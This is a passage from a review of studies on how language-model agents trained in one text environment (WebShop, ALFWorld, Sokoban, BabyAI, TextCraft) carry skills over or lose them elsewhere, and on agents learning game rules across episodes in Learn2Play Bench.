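Positive transfer was common and sometimes large. Training in SearchQA raised the score in WebShop, which also requires searching, by 18.5 points. Xi and colleagues found that the untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, whereas the trained one had learned to search for the key details.

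The worst result came from training in BabyAI, which lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on this list and then struggled to produce valid actions without it. If they are right, this failure resembles that of the *Sonic* agent that used the on-screen timer, since the model learned from a feature of its training environment that other environments lack.

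Models trained in several environments one after the other kept most of their earlier skills. A model trained first in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft and still scored 86.3 in WebShop. But training in another environment didn't always improve scores in unseen ones. A model trained only in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. Xi and colleagues also trained models in all five environments, with good results in each. Those results don't measure performance in new environments, because all five were used for training.

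A study from Meta two months earlier had found mostly harm. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop and ALFWorld again, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The untrained model almost always failed in two of them, so the researchers first prepared two versions of it, one with a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other with recorded examples from three of the environments.

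Training from the second starting point raised the success rate in the training environment by 20 to 61 points, but lowered it in the other environments in all 12 combinations, by 4.4 points on average. From the first starting point, the success rate in the other environments fell in four of six combinations and rose slightly in two. Both increases were in Sokoban, from 12.5% to 12.8% and 14.0%, and are too small to mean much.

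The two studies found opposite effects for the same pair of environments. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3. In the Meta study, it lowered WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.2% with one starting point and from 38.3% to 30.5% with the other. The models and training details differ, so there are many possible reasons. One possibility, which neither experiment tested, is that the Meta researchers had already prepared their model for WebShop, so it had a specific skill to lose, while the other model had no such preparation and could gain from general practice at acting step by step.

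Liu, Guan and colleagues also studied what makes an environment good for training. Realism didn't seem to matter. Models trained in Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, kept more of their other skills than models trained in the more realistic ALFWorld. The better environments had longer descriptions of each situation and needed longer plans. But the study compared only four environments, so many other differences could explain the ranking.

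They therefore tested the effect of description length directly by adding irrelevant details, such as a wall that is painted blue, which is a form of data augmentation in text. Average success rates in the unseen environments rose by between 6% and 43% in relative terms, depending on the training environment and starting point. For the model trained in ALFWorld from the first starting point, WebShop success rose from 15.2% to 23.8%, which recovered almost half of the loss from the 34.4% it had before training. Sokoban success fell slightly in the same run.

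Preparing the model with recorded examples from an environment helped the model keep its skill there during later training. After training in WebShop, success in ALFWorld fell by 22% in relative terms with such examples and by 58% without them. But in Sokoban, which the examples didn't cover, the prepared model's success rate fell by 36%, while the unprepared model's rose by 2%.

### Carrying a rule to a new version of the same game

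An agent may also learn during the test by keeping notes from one episode to the next while its weights stay fixed. It can then overfit to its own experience. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 20 new text games whose hidden rules are often the opposite of what a player would expect. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. A model therefore can't rely on what it already knows and has to learn from the results of its actions.

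In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout can change between episodes while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues had agents play these games with either the same version in all ten episodes or a new version each time. They measured the *learning slope*, the average rise in score per episode after rescaling scores to a common range across games. An agent that only remembers which moves worked can improve when the version stays the same, but not when it changes each episode.

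Seven models in the same harness had an average slope of about 4.2 points per episode when the version stayed the same and 2.8 when it changed. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell the most, from 4.90 to 2.23, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster with changing versions, 3.57 against 3.16, but with three trials per game this could easily be chance. The slope also depends on the starting score, because an agent that does well in its first episode has less room to improve.

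The records of play suggest where the differences come from. In a game where the player must please a series of bosses, Opus 5 took a rule it had learned from earlier bosses and applied it to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Some weaker agents remembered a choice only by its position on a menu and repeated it after the menu had changed, the text-game equivalent of replaying a memorised list of button presses.

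Agents can also draw too broad a rule from their experience. One method that Li and colleagues tested, called EvoTest, rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one combination failed, and EvoTest added an instruction to avoid many others that the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of past episodes gave better results than EvoTest or any other method that condensed the record into lessons. With Opus 5, EvoTest had higher average and peak scores than keeping the full record.
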